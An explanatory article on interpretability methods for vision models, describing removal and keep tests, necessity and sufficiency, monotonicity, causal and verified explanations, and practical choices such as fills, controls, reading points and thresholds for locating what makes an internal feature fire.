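# Finding the image region that causes an internal feature to fire: removal tests, keep tests and box search

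## Why is the place where a feature fires not always the place that made it fire?

Researchers use region tests to find which part of an image causes an internal feature of a computer vision model to switch on. They alter part of the image, run the model again, and check whether the feature's activation has changed. In a removal test, they replace a chosen region with a fill, such as noise, blur or a mean colour, and leave the rest of the image unchanged. In a keep test, they preserve the region and fill everything else.

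Many models compute a feature separately at each position in the image, so the position where its value is highest is easy to look up. But vision transformers, a widely used type of image model, move information between positions, so that peak may fall on bare floor while the cause is elsewhere in the picture. Finding the cause may therefore require an experiment.

### What an internal feature is

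An internal feature is a quantity computed inside a model that people interpret as detecting something. Its activation is its value on a given image, either at one position or pooled over all positions.

The simplest example is a neuron in a convolutional network, an image model built from small filters that slide across the picture. The neuron applies the same filter at every position, producing a grid of activations called its feature map. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) looked at the nine image patches that most strongly activated one feature map in the fifth layer of their network. The patches seemed to have little in common, but projecting the activity back onto the pixels highlighted the grass behind the objects.

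A concept score is a number for a concept that a person has named, such as "striped". A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts scores for a list of named concepts and then predicts the image's class from those scores. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that the concept layer of such a model has no spatial resolution. Each score applies to the whole image, so it has no firing location.

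The third example is a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active latents out of many, in the hope that each latent stands for one thing. Stevens and colleagues use this encoder:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

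Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vision model's vector for one image patch at one layer. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, multiplies the result by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which has one row per latent, and adds a second learned offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$. ReLU then sets negative values to zero. A decoder rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from the latents. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the latents' total activation, so most latents are zero on any one patch. Stevens and colleagues obtained 24,576 latents from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One of them fires on car accidents, plane crashes and cartoon drawings of crashes.

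People find SAE features easier to interpret than neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a blind comparison in which its authors and 16 non-experts rated samples of both, and SAE features scored higher at every layer.

The encoder formula takes only a single patch's vector as input. If a latent fires over the floor because of a dog across the room, the floor patch's vector must already have contained information about the dog.

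### Receptive fields, tokens and attention

In a convolutional network, a deep unit may fire some distance from its cause, but the cause must lie within the unit's receptive field, the square of pixels around its position that can influence it. A filter in the first layer covers a few pixels, a filter in the second layer covers a few outputs of the first, and so on, so the receptive field grows with depth.

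*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) removed the limit by introducing the vision transformer. The model cuts the image into square patches, so a 224 by 224 pixel image with patches 16 pixels wide gives 196 patches. It turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. Another token, the class token, starts with no image content and collects a summary that the classifier uses at the end. All the tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and self-attention mixes them in each layer.

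Self-attention works as follows. From every token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query $\mathbf{q}_i$ of token $i$ with the key $\mathbf{k}_j$ of every token $j$, and a softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{update}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

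$D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer adds the update to token $i$'s existing vector. Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel, and a further step then processes each token on its own. Distance in the image affects attention only through what the model has learned about position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image, while others stayed local.

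An example with invented numbers shows how a latent can fire at a place that didn't cause it to fire. A photograph shows a dog on the left and bare floor on the right. We track two directions in the token vectors, one for "there is a dog" and one for "fur at this spot". The dog's token starts with 5 on the first direction and 8 on the second, and the floor's token starts with 0 on both.

In the next layer, one head copies the dog component between tokens but not the fur component. The floor's token attends to the dog's token with a weight of 0.3, so its dog component rises to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The dog's token attends to itself with a weight of 0.2, so its dog component rises to 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. Suppose an SAE latent computes the dog component minus the fur component minus 1. Over the floor it gets 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5 and fires. Over the dog it gets 6 − 8 − 1 = −3, which ReLU sets to zero. If someone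 paints out the dog, the floor's value falls to −1 and the latent stops firing there.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found latents that behave this way in DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. For several classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one of the three most important latents was active across much of the image but not on the animal. When the researchers masked the rabbit, fox or cat, the latent stopped firing. They call these latents "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a kind of learned negation, meaning that the object exists but not here. The masking shows only that the activity outside the object depends on the object, not that it represents negation.

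Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a more complicated case in CLIP. A latent they label "Despair" activates most strongly on a patch of background floor, so labelling it from its peak would be misleading. They traced the activation back through the network to a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and they report that the latent fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face.

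### The detour through the class token

Object information can also reach the background in two steps. The class token gathers it from the object's patches, and background patches then pick it up from the class token. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, write a simplified update that separates this route from direct exchange between patches:

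$$p_i^{\text{new}} = p_i + \alpha_i\,c + \sum_j \beta_{ij}\,p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the token of patch $i$ as it enters a layer, $p_i^{\text{new}}$ is the same token as it leaves, and $c$ is the class token. The attention weight $\alpha_i$ is the share that patch $i$ gives to the class token, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the share it gives to patch $j$. If every patch gives the class token a weight of at least $\varepsilon$ at each layer, and the class token does not change direction, then each layer multiplies the gap between patches and class token, relative to the class token's length, by at most $1 - \varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at most 54 percent of the original gap remains after twelve layers. Real class tokens do change direction, so this shrinkage is a tendency and not a guarantee.

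The experiment is stronger evidence. In 100 photographs, Ma and colleagues picked out the background patches that received more attention from DINOv2's class token in the last layer than any object patch did. At layer 15, these patches gave 40 percent of their own attention to the class token, and their vectors grew abnormally long only some layers later. When the researchers capped the attention that patches could give to the class token at 0.2, the average length of these abnormal vectors fell from 523 to 289. When they blocked that attention entirely, it fell to 124. The average for ordinary background patches fell only from 54 to 49.

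So the class token does feed something into these patches. It is less clear whether this is mostly the object's identity, since the experiment measured vector lengths and attention, not SAE latents. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates the unusually long tokens more with low-level structure and texture. Blocking this route would also not make every feature local, because patches would still exchange information directly. The DINOv2 version in which Fel and colleagues found their "Elsewhere" latents already had register tokens, extra tokens that other researchers had added to draw global information away from the background.

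Despite this mixing, each token keeps much of the information from its original patch, because each layer adds its update to the existing token. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared tokens in the final block with the input patches and found that each token was most similar to the patch at its own location. The place where a feature fires is therefore a reasonable first guess at the place that made it fire, and for most features it is probably right. Han and colleagues flagged mismatches in about 14 percent of the latents they inspected at the worst layer, and far fewer in early layers.

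### Three ways to ask where the evidence is

An activation map shows where in the image a feature's activation is high. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel or patch by its estimated influence on a chosen output or feature. An intervention alters part of the image to measure how much the feature's activation changes.

Activation maps take almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the values, and they are still commonly used as evidence of what a feature means. *D-Scope* (2026), which studies image generators, takes the token with the largest activation in each image and crops a patch around it as the feature's "visual evidence". *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) keeps only the patches where a latent is positive and masks the rest before interpreting it. For the "Despair" latent, a crop around the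 peak activation would show the floor and leave out the pills.

Saliency maps are meant to show which pixels influence a model's output or one of its features. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed an early version from the gradient of a class score with respect to the image, which gives the change in the score for a tiny change in each pixel. The same calculation works with an SAE latent in place of the class score. Han and colleagues used a more elaborate method of this kind to find the pills. But a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and removing a whole object can have a quite different effect. Stevens and colleagues treat a saliency map as a hypothesis that still needs a controlled experiment. In their own experiments, they edit the latent and observe the model's output. To test a region, we instead edit the image and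 measure how the latent changes.

### Where region tests came from

The idea is older than deep learning. *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (Tanaka, 1996) describes a reduction method for cells in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition system. The experimenters faced much the same problem as someone with an unlabelled SAE latent. A cell responded to some objects and not to others, and nobody knew what in those objects caused the response.

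The researchers first showed an anaesthetised monkey many three-dimensional models of animals and plants while recording from one cell. They filmed the objects that made the cell respond and found the most effective image. Then they simplified that image step by step, checking the cell's response each time, until they had the smallest combination of features that still produced the cell's strongest response. For one cell, they reduced a picture of a water bottle to a vertical ellipse with a downward projection.

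Another cell preferred a model of a pear. It needed a rounded head joined to a rounded body by a smooth, concave neck. Neither the head nor the body alone produced a response, and a straight or sharp-cornered neck cut the response by about 80 percent. An experimenter who had shown the parts one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered, which is why the method starts from a whole image that makes the cell respond and takes things away. The result still depends on which objects the experimenter showed and which simplifications they tried.

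Rohit and Chakravarthy (2011), in *A convolutional neural network model of the neural responses of inferotemporal cortex*, imitated the procedure on a small artificial network with twelve training images. Zeiler and Fergus used a cruder version, which caught on in computer vision. They slid a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at each position, recording the probability of the correct class and the total activity of the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the intact photograph.

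A feature map and the classifier could depend on different parts of the same image. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map depended on the lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another picture, the map depended on people's faces and the classifier on a dog. Anyone looking for the cause of a feature therefore has to measure the feature itself during the test, rather than the classifier's output.

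In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used occlusion to measure the real receptive fields of hidden units, as opposed to the theoretical ones that follow from the network's design. For each unit, they took the images that excited it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different spot in each copy with an 11-by-11-pixel square of random values. They mapped how much the activation dropped at each spot, which showed which parts of the image mattered. They then shifted the maps to put the unit's peak at the centre, and averaged them.

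In the last convolutional stage of a network trained on scenes, the measured receptive fields were about 72 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical width of 195. The units mostly depended on nearby parts of the image, even though more distant parts could have affected them.

The same paper describes a forerunner of the keep test, and Zhou and colleagues cite Tanaka's work as an inspiration for it. They divided a correctly classified scene into segments and repeatedly removed the one whose removal lowered the class score least, until the network misclassified the scene. When they used hand-drawn object outlines from a public image collection, the reduced bedroom images still contained the bed in 87 percent of cases, a wall in 28 percent and a window in 21 percent. This procedure tested the network's output rather than a hidden unit, but the same search can be applied directly to a feature.

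Centring each map on the unit's peak before averaging makes sense in a convolutional network, where the cause must lie around the peak. In a vision transformer, the cause may lie to the left of the peak in one image and far above it in the next, so averaging would blur it out. In later work, Han and colleagues instead rank the patches of each image separately by their estimated influence on the latent, then add them to a blank image in that order to see how quickly the activation returns.

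*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) blurred the regions where selected latents fired in pictures of aircraft and, for comparison, blurred random regions. Blurring the firing regions weakened the classifier's evidence more, especially when the blur also covered neighbouring patches. The study chose these regions by activation and measured the effect on the classifier, so it shows that they matter to the classifier's answer but leaves open what made the latents fire.

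## What does it mean for a region to be necessary or sufficient?

A region of a photograph is necessary if it passes the removal test, meaning that blurring it switches the latent off. The latent may also depend on something elsewhere in the photograph, so only a keep test can show whether the region is sufficient to activate the latent by itself. Many regions pass only one of the two tests.

### The two tests in symbols

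Let $x$ be an image and let $R$ be a region, meaning any set of its pixels. $\bar R$ is the rest of the image. The fill $b$ is a second image of the same size, such as a flat grey square or a blurred copy of $x$. Write $x_R\,b_{\bar R}$ for the composite that takes its pixels from $x$ inside the region and from $b$ outside it. The feature's activation on an image is $z$, and the feature is on when $z$ reaches a threshold $t$ that the researcher fixed beforehand. Then

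$$R \text{ is necessary if } z(b_R\,x_{\bar R}) < t, \qquad R \text{ is sufficient if } z(x_R\,b_{\bar R}) \ge t.$$

Both definitions assume that the feature is on for the full image and off for the fill alone. If the fill alone switches the feature on, a keep test is pointless, because even a region with no pixels would pass it. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the empty set as the explanation in this case.

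Removing a region $R$ means replacing its pixels with the fill and leaving the rest of the image, $\bar R$, unchanged. Keeping $\bar R$ with the same fill produces the same composite, so one run of the model tests both whether $R$ is necessary and whether $\bar R$ is sufficient. If both tests also use the same threshold, $R$ is necessary exactly when $\bar R$ is not sufficient, meaning that the pixels outside $R$ can't keep the feature on by themselves.

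To learn whether the box is also sufficient, the researcher must run the second composite. Together, the two runs show whether the box is necessary, sufficient, both or neither, and they show the same for its surroundings. If the box is necessary but not sufficient, its surroundings are also necessary but not sufficient. If the box is both necessary and sufficient, its surroundings are neither.

This equivalence holds only if the two tests are otherwise identical. If the removal test fills with blur and the keep test fills with grey, they produce different composites. The equivalence can also fail if the tests use different thresholds. For example, if "off" means below 0.5, "on" means above 1.5, and removing the box leaves an activation of 1, then the box fails the removal test and its surroundings fail the keep test.

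### Three toy features

Suppose only two regions of an image matter, A and B. Let $a$ be 1 if A is present and 0 if the fill covers it, and define $b$ the same way for B (in this example $b$ no longer stands for the fill). The threshold is 1.

| $a$ | $b$ | What the model sees | AND: $2ab$ | OR: $2\max(a,b)$ | Suppressed: $2a(1-b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the full image | 2 | 2 | 0 |
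| 1 | 0 | B removed, A kept | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | A removed, B kept | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | only fill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AND feature is on for the full image and switches off when either region is removed, so each region is necessary and neither is sufficient on its own. The monkey cell that preferred a pear likewise needed both the pear's head and its body.

With the OR feature, removal tests fail instead. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing because the other region still makes the feature fire. Neither region is necessary, but each is sufficient. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) gives the example of a cat photograph that a classifier might label correctly from the ears and nose, from the tail and hind paws, or from the front paws and fur.

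This redundancy occurs in real networks. Chockler and Kelly's group found four separate parts of one starfish photograph that were each enough for the label "starfish". Chockler and colleagues found a mix of the two patterns in a picture of a partly hidden bus. The rear tyre alone was enough for "bus", while the front tyre seemed to need a small piece of the rear one as well.

The suppressed feature is off for the full image, and removing B switches it on. B contains nothing that activates the feature, but its presence suppresses it. A researcher could easily miss this, because people usually pick test images where the feature is already on. These would include images with A but without B, where A is both necessary and sufficient and neither test reveals B.

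### Monotonicity

For a given image and fill, a feature is monotone if uncovering more of the image never turns it off. Formally, if keeping $S$ leaves the feature on, keeping any region that contains $S$ leaves it on too. The AND and OR features are monotone, but the suppressed feature isn't, because uncovering B while A is visible turns it off.

For a monotone feature, any necessary region, meaning one whose removal switches the feature off, must overlap every sufficient region. Suppose $R$ is necessary, $S$ is sufficient, and they share no pixels. Then $S$ lies within $\bar R$, the part of the image left after removing $R$. Keeping only $S$ leaves the feature on, so by monotonicity keeping only $\bar R$ does too. But $R$ is necessary, so keeping only $\bar R$ switches the feature off, which is a contradiction.

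In a search, this means that if removing a single patch switches a monotone feature off, that patch belongs to every sufficient region, and a box that leaves it out can't pass the keep test. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) proves the corresponding result for explanations that must hold whatever values the other pixels take. It also describes how to build a minimal explanation by listing all the minimal sets of pixels whose alteration changes the output, then choosing a smallest possible collection of pixels that includes at least one from each set. In the AND example those sets are {A} and {B}, so the explanation has to be {A, B}. In the OR example the only such set is {A, B}, so either region will do.

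Monotonicity also reduces an exponential number of checks to one. Suppose a researcher keeps 20 of an image's 196 patches and wants to know whether the feature stays on for all of the roughly $10^{53}$ ways to show or fill the other 176. If the feature is monotone, checking the case with all 176 filled is enough, because every other combination only uncovers more patches. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses the same shortcut when erasing named concepts from a classifier's internal vector.

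Revealing more of an image can change the label even when the pixels already visible were sufficient for it. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels that was enough for ResNet50, a convolutional network, to label a photograph "ladybug". When they uncovered a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives the number as both 10 and 20), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the label was "ladybug" again.

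The overlap rule fails on this image. Let $S$ be the small sufficient set, and let $R$ be everything except $S$ and the few extra pixels. Removing $R$ leaves only $S$ and the extra pixels, and the network calls that picture an eft, so $R$ is necessary for "ladybug". But $S$ is sufficient and shares no pixels with $R$.

A label can change because another class's score overtakes the original class's score, even if the original score hasn't fallen. Whether a single feature fires depends only on its own value and a fixed threshold, so it may follow monotonicity more reliably than a label does. But the suppressed feature in the table still violates monotonicity, so a researcher who relies on it should check it on at least some larger regions.

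Monotonicity also affects what "smallest" means. A sufficient region is strictly minimal if no smaller region inside it is sufficient. In practice, researchers usually check only that removing any single patch turns the feature off. The two checks agree for monotone features. If a feature is not monotone, removing one patch may turn it off and removing a second may turn it back on, so a region can pass the single-patch check and still contain a smaller sufficient region.

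Neither check finds the minimum, which is the smallest sufficient region in the image. A photograph may contain one minimal region of five patches and another of thirty.

### Explanations relative to a stated set of images

A keep test with grey fill shows only that the region is enough when everything around it is grey. The region might not be enough against a garden background, or with half of the original background restored. Chockler and Halpern make this dependence on the background explicit with a definition from the theory of actual causality, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. The theory concerns when one particular event caused another.

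The definition treats each pixel as a variable and the classifier's label as an outcome that depends on all of them. It also requires a stated set $\mathcal K$ of contexts, which for a classifier are simply images. The same definition works for a feature if "the feature is on" replaces the label. The pixels of $R$, with the values they have in $x$, then explain why the feature is on, relative to $\mathcal K$, under four conditions:

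1. Pasting $R$ into any image in $\mathcal K$ leaves the feature on: $z(x_R\,u_{\bar R}) \ge t$ for every $u$ in $\mathcal K$.
2. In every image in $\mathcal K$ that already contains $R$ and has the feature on, at least one pixel of $R$ is part of an actual cause. When pixels don't influence one another, an actual cause is a minimal set of pixels that could switch the feature off by taking other values.
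3. No smaller region inside $R$ meets these conditions.
4. At least one image in $\mathcal K$ contains $R$ and has the feature on.

The second condition is a weak form of necessity. Removing $R$ alone doesn't have to switch the feature off, since pixels outside $R$ may have to change too. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the reason with an election in which three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. Each vote is enough to elect the candidate, but withdrawing any one of them wouldn't change the result. Under their definition, each vote is an explanation. An earlier definition by Mothilal and colleagues required some part of the explanation to be a complete cause by itself in every context, so it accepted only all three votes together. Chockler and Halpern find this counterintuitive.

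They also prove that the necessity condition follows from sufficiency and minimality if $\mathcal K$ contains every possible image, the pixels don't affect one another, and at least one image switches the feature off. The definition then reduces to a minimal sufficient set of pixels, with the other pixels free to take any values that $\mathcal K$ allows.

An ordinary keep test is the special case in which $\mathcal K$ contains one image, the fill. Chockler and colleagues use this single-context version in ReX, a tool that searches for small sufficient regions. They prove that even in this case, it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a given set of pixels is an explanation. The problem is hard because, although the keep test takes only one run of the model, every smaller region must also be ruled out.

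In the suppressed example, a larger $\mathcal K$ changes whether A is sufficient. In a keep test on A, B is filled in and the feature is on, so A counts as sufficient. If $\mathcal K$ contains all four rows of the table, A is no longer sufficient, because the feature is off when A and B are both visible. The explanation becomes "A is present and B is covered". Explanations under this definition consist of pixel values, so they can include a blank patch.

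Adding contexts can only make sufficiency harder to achieve. A region that is sufficient against grey, blur and noise is also sufficient against grey alone, so it contains a region that is minimal for grey. The region for all three contexts is usually larger than the one for grey.

The overlap rule also holds without any assumption about the network if $\mathcal K$ contains every partial covering of the original image. Removing a necessary region produces one of these coverings and turns the feature off. But a region that is sufficient in all of the coverings, and shares no pixels with the removed region, would keep the feature on in that image, which is a contradiction.

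Chockler and colleagues argue against putting every possible image into $\mathcal K$ for image classifiers, because requiring a region to work whatever the other pixels show gives much less intuitive results. For example, a patch of fur may be enough for a model to recognise a cat in the original photograph, but the model may well answer "elephant" if someone pastes an elephant over the rest of the picture. We would learn little from that about why the model recognised the cat. The choice of $\mathcal K$ therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know, and researchers should report it with their results, just as they should report the fill used in a keep test.

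### Verified explanations

Testing a region against several fills leaves infinitely many others untested. Verified explanations cover all of them within a limit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, present a system called VeriX+ that looks for a set of pixels $R$ such that no small change to the other pixels can alter the output by more than a tolerance $\delta$. In the notation used above, with $z$ as the output,

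$$\|u_{\bar R} - x_{\bar R}\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; |z(x_R\,u_{\bar R}) - z(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } u.$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ limits how far the other pixels may move, and $p$ determines how to measure that distance. With $p = \infty$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, all of these pixels may change at the same time by up to 0.05 each, so one with brightness 0.50 may take any value from 0.45 to 0.55. For a classifier, the predicted class must stay the same.

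Testing examples can't prove a claim about infinitely many images, so VeriX+ uses a neural network verifier, a program that analyzes the range of outputs the network can produce. If the verifier proves that changing a batch of pixels can't matter, VeriX+ drops the batch from the explanation. If it finds a counterexample or reaches no answer, VeriX+ splits the batch and tries again, keeping any single pixel that the verifier can't prove irrelevant. Some pixels may therefore stay in an explanation only because the verifier reached no answer.

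With a small $\varepsilon$, the background of a photograph stays recognisable, so a verified explanation doesn't show that the feature would survive the background's removal. The keep test does remove the background, but it tries only one replacement. A region could therefore pass either test and fail the other. Verification guarantees that a region is sufficient for every fill only when $\varepsilon$ is large enough to let each background pixel take any value and the tolerance keeps the feature above its threshold.

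The verified definition's advantage over the keep test is that adding pixels to a verified explanation can't invalidate it, because fixing more pixels only reduces the set of images the guarantee has to cover. The definition is therefore monotone even when the network isn't. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) accordingly states that sufficient sets and output-changing sets overlap for any bound $\varepsilon$, as long as both use the same bound.

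VeriX+ takes a lot of computation, and the examples that Wu and colleagues show come from small images. For one handwritten digit, VeriX+ found an explanation of 137 pixels, compared with 187 for its predecessor VeriX, in about a twelfth of the time. For a traffic sign, it reduced the explanation from 276 pixels to 117. They also applied the method to a transformer that processes pictures from a taxiing aircraft. A keep test needs only one ordinary run of the model for each region, which is a large part of its appeal for a feature deep inside a big vision transformer.

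### Scores for one image

Whether a region counts as necessary or sufficient depends heavily on the threshold. For example, suppose a feature adds its evidence, $z = a + b$, and the full image gives 2 while either region alone gives 1. With a threshold of 1, it looks like the OR feature, because each region is sufficient and neither is necessary. With a threshold of 1.5, the same feature looks like the AND feature, because it needs both regions.

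Reporting how much activation survives avoids this:

$$\text{retained}(R) = \frac{z(x_R\,b_{\bar R})}{z(x)}, \qquad \text{lost}(R) = 1 - \frac{z(b_R\,x_{\bar R})}{z(x)}.$$

For the additive feature, keeping only one region preserves half the activation, and removing one loses half. For the AND feature, keeping only one region preserves none of the activation, and removing one loses all of it. The earlier equivalence still holds, because the share of activation lost by removing a region equals one minus the share preserved by keeping only its surroundings.

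Kelly and Chockler's definition requires the kept region to restore at least a fraction $\delta$ of the original confidence, as well as the label. In one of their examples, ResNet50 classified a photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small region preserved the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger region that was both sufficient and necessary reached 0.757, more than the full photograph. To bring the confidence back down to 0.6, they had to add pixels until 82 percent of the image was visible. Some of the added pixels lowered the score, as B does in the suppressed example.

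Chockler and colleagues use the size of sufficient sets to score each pixel. A pixel's degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it, or zero if no minimal sufficient set contains it. If we count regions instead of pixels, A has a responsibility of 1/2 for the AND feature and 1 for the OR feature.

When a region explains the output in only some contexts, Chockler and Halpern grade the explanation with two probabilities, $(\alpha, \beta)$. The first, $\alpha$, is the probability that the necessity condition holds among images that already contain the region and have the output. The second, $\beta$, is the probability that the output holds after the region is set to its original values in an image drawn from $\mathcal K$. If the four rows of the table are equally likely, region A scores (1, 0.5) for the AND feature, because B is visible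 half the time, and (1, 1) for the OR feature.

These numbers depend on how common each kind of image is. Chockler and Halpern consider a scanner that looks for brain tumours and almost always outputs "no tumour". In a typical population, a single pixel can score highly as an explanation of that answer because nearly every scan with that pixel value gets the same answer. They suggest drawing the images from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be very close to 1. The explanation would then have to cover all the most likely tumour sites.

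### Rates over many images

A single photograph may be unusual, so researchers also count how often a result holds. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, define three rates in a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. For each of $n$ eligible images, let $N_i$ be 1 if image $i$ passes the necessity test and 0 otherwise, and let $S_i$ record sufficiency in the same way. Then

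$$\mathrm{NR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i N_i, \qquad \mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i S_i, \qquad \mathrm{NSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i N_i S_i.$$

The three measures are the necessity rate, the sufficiency rate and the joint rate. An image is eligible only if the model answers correctly with the original picture and incorrectly with a plain grey one. The corresponding rule for a region test is that the feature must be on for the original image and off for the fill alone.

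The joint rate can distinguish features that have the same necessity and sufficiency rates. Suppose a feature needs both regions in half of its images, but either region alone is enough in the other half. Region A then has a necessity rate of 50 percent and a sufficiency rate of 50 percent, but a joint rate of zero. For another feature, A could be both necessary and sufficient in half of the images and irrelevant in the rest, which would give the same two rates but a joint rate of 50 percent.

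Huang and Wang swapped components of a model's internal state, not regions of the picture, but their results show the same kind of gap. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B images of national flags and asked for the country's capital. They then copied the components related to the country from the run with the flag into a run with a grey image. With the largest set of components, the model recovered the right capital in about 85 percent of cases. The components were both necessary and sufficient in only 15 percent. Huang and Wang suggest that other components may also support the original answer, which would be OR-type redundancy.

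Many studies report only a removal rate. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) masked image regions and measured how often four older multimodal models changed their answers. The rates ranged from 59 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 86 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A removal rate is evidence only about necessity, and a low rate can mean either that the region was irrelevant or that the model had the same evidence elsewhere.

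Redundancy may also become more common as models grow. Huang and Wang repeated their flag test on nine models from three families, and in each family the necessity rate fell with model size. The sufficiency rate rose with size in two of the families and fell in the third.

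## How is a region test run on a real feature, and what does it need as a control?

A removal test on a real feature needs at least two runs of the model for each image, one on the intact picture and one on the altered picture. It also needs control runs, in which the researcher makes the same alteration to regions of similar size elsewhere in the image, to measure how much the feature's activation falls under any disturbance.

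1. Pick images in which the feature is strongly on, and check that it is off when the fill covers the whole picture.
2. Fix the point at which to read the feature, either one position or a summary over all positions.
3. Fix the threshold below which the feature counts as off.
4. Choose the region to test. It may come from an activation map, a saliency map, a person's guess or an automatic search.
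5. Replace the region's pixels with the fill and leave the rest of the image alone.
6. Run the model again and read the feature at the same point.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 on several control regions in the same image.
8. Report the drop for the tested region minus the average drop for the controls, together with the share of images in which each kind of region switched the feature off.

A keep test needs controls too, in the form of kept regions of equal size elsewhere in the image.

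With $K$ control regions $C_1, \dots, C_K$, the difference in step 8 is

$$D(R) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z(b_{C_k}\,x_{\bar C_k}) \;-\; z(b_R\,x_{\bar R}).$$

The intact activation $z(x)$ appears in both drops and cancels. If a feature starts at 5, falls to 1 when the tested region is removed and averages 4.2 when the control regions are removed, then $D$ is 3.2. The raw drop of 4 would overstate the region's effect.

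The check on the fill in step 1 matters because the choice of fill can change the result. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) reports a masking test on a classifier that labels how photographs are composed. Blurring the entire image pushed only 26 percent of its predictions below the decision threshold, while replacing the image with a mean colour pushed 76 percent below it. If a prediction survives blurring the whole image, the fact that it also survives blurring one corner is poor evidence that the corner doesn't matter.

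### The reading point

A feature in a vision transformer has a value at every token, and choosing a different token to measure can reverse the result of a region test. This choice doesn't arise with a classifier's output, which has one score per class.

In an invented example, a picture of two dogs is cut into 196 patches. A latent has the value 6 on ten patches of the left dog, 5 on ten patches of the right dog, and 0 elsewhere. Painting out the left dog leaves the values on the right dog unchanged.

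| Reading | Intact | Left dog removed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token on the left dog | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Maximum over tokens | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| Mean over tokens | 0.56 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Number of active tokens | 20 | 10 | 50% |

With a threshold of 3, the left dog is necessary when judged by the single token and unnecessary when judged by the maximum. Both results are correct, because the single token shows what made the latent fire at that spot, while the maximum shows whether the picture still contains anything the latent responds to.

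Published work uses all of these readings. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) compares several and notes that the mean rises when a feature appears in many places, whereas the maximum depends only on the strongest location. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) averages each neuron's activation over all patches to get one score per image. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) counts the patches on which a latent is active.

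The mean can mislead for sparse latents. A latent that fires at 6 on one patch out of 196 has a mean of about 0.03. If the fill raises the latent by 0.05 on every patch, the mean goes up even though the original peak is gone.

To explain a particular activation, one should therefore find the peak on the intact image and keep reading that token, wherever the tested region lies. For the "Despair" latent, that means reading the floor patch while covering the pills. The possible reading points should include the class token. In the early layers of CLIP, the only mismatched latents that Han and colleagues found were ones that fired only at the class token, so reading only image patches would give zero for them even on the intact image.

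### The threshold

The researcher has to decide how far a feature's activation must fall to count as off because, unlike a class label, it doesn't flip at a definite point.

For an SAE latent, zero is the obvious candidate for the activity threshold. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) treats a feature as active on a token wherever its value is positive. But under this rule, a latent that falls from 6 to 0.01 would still count as active. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* uses a small positive threshold instead.

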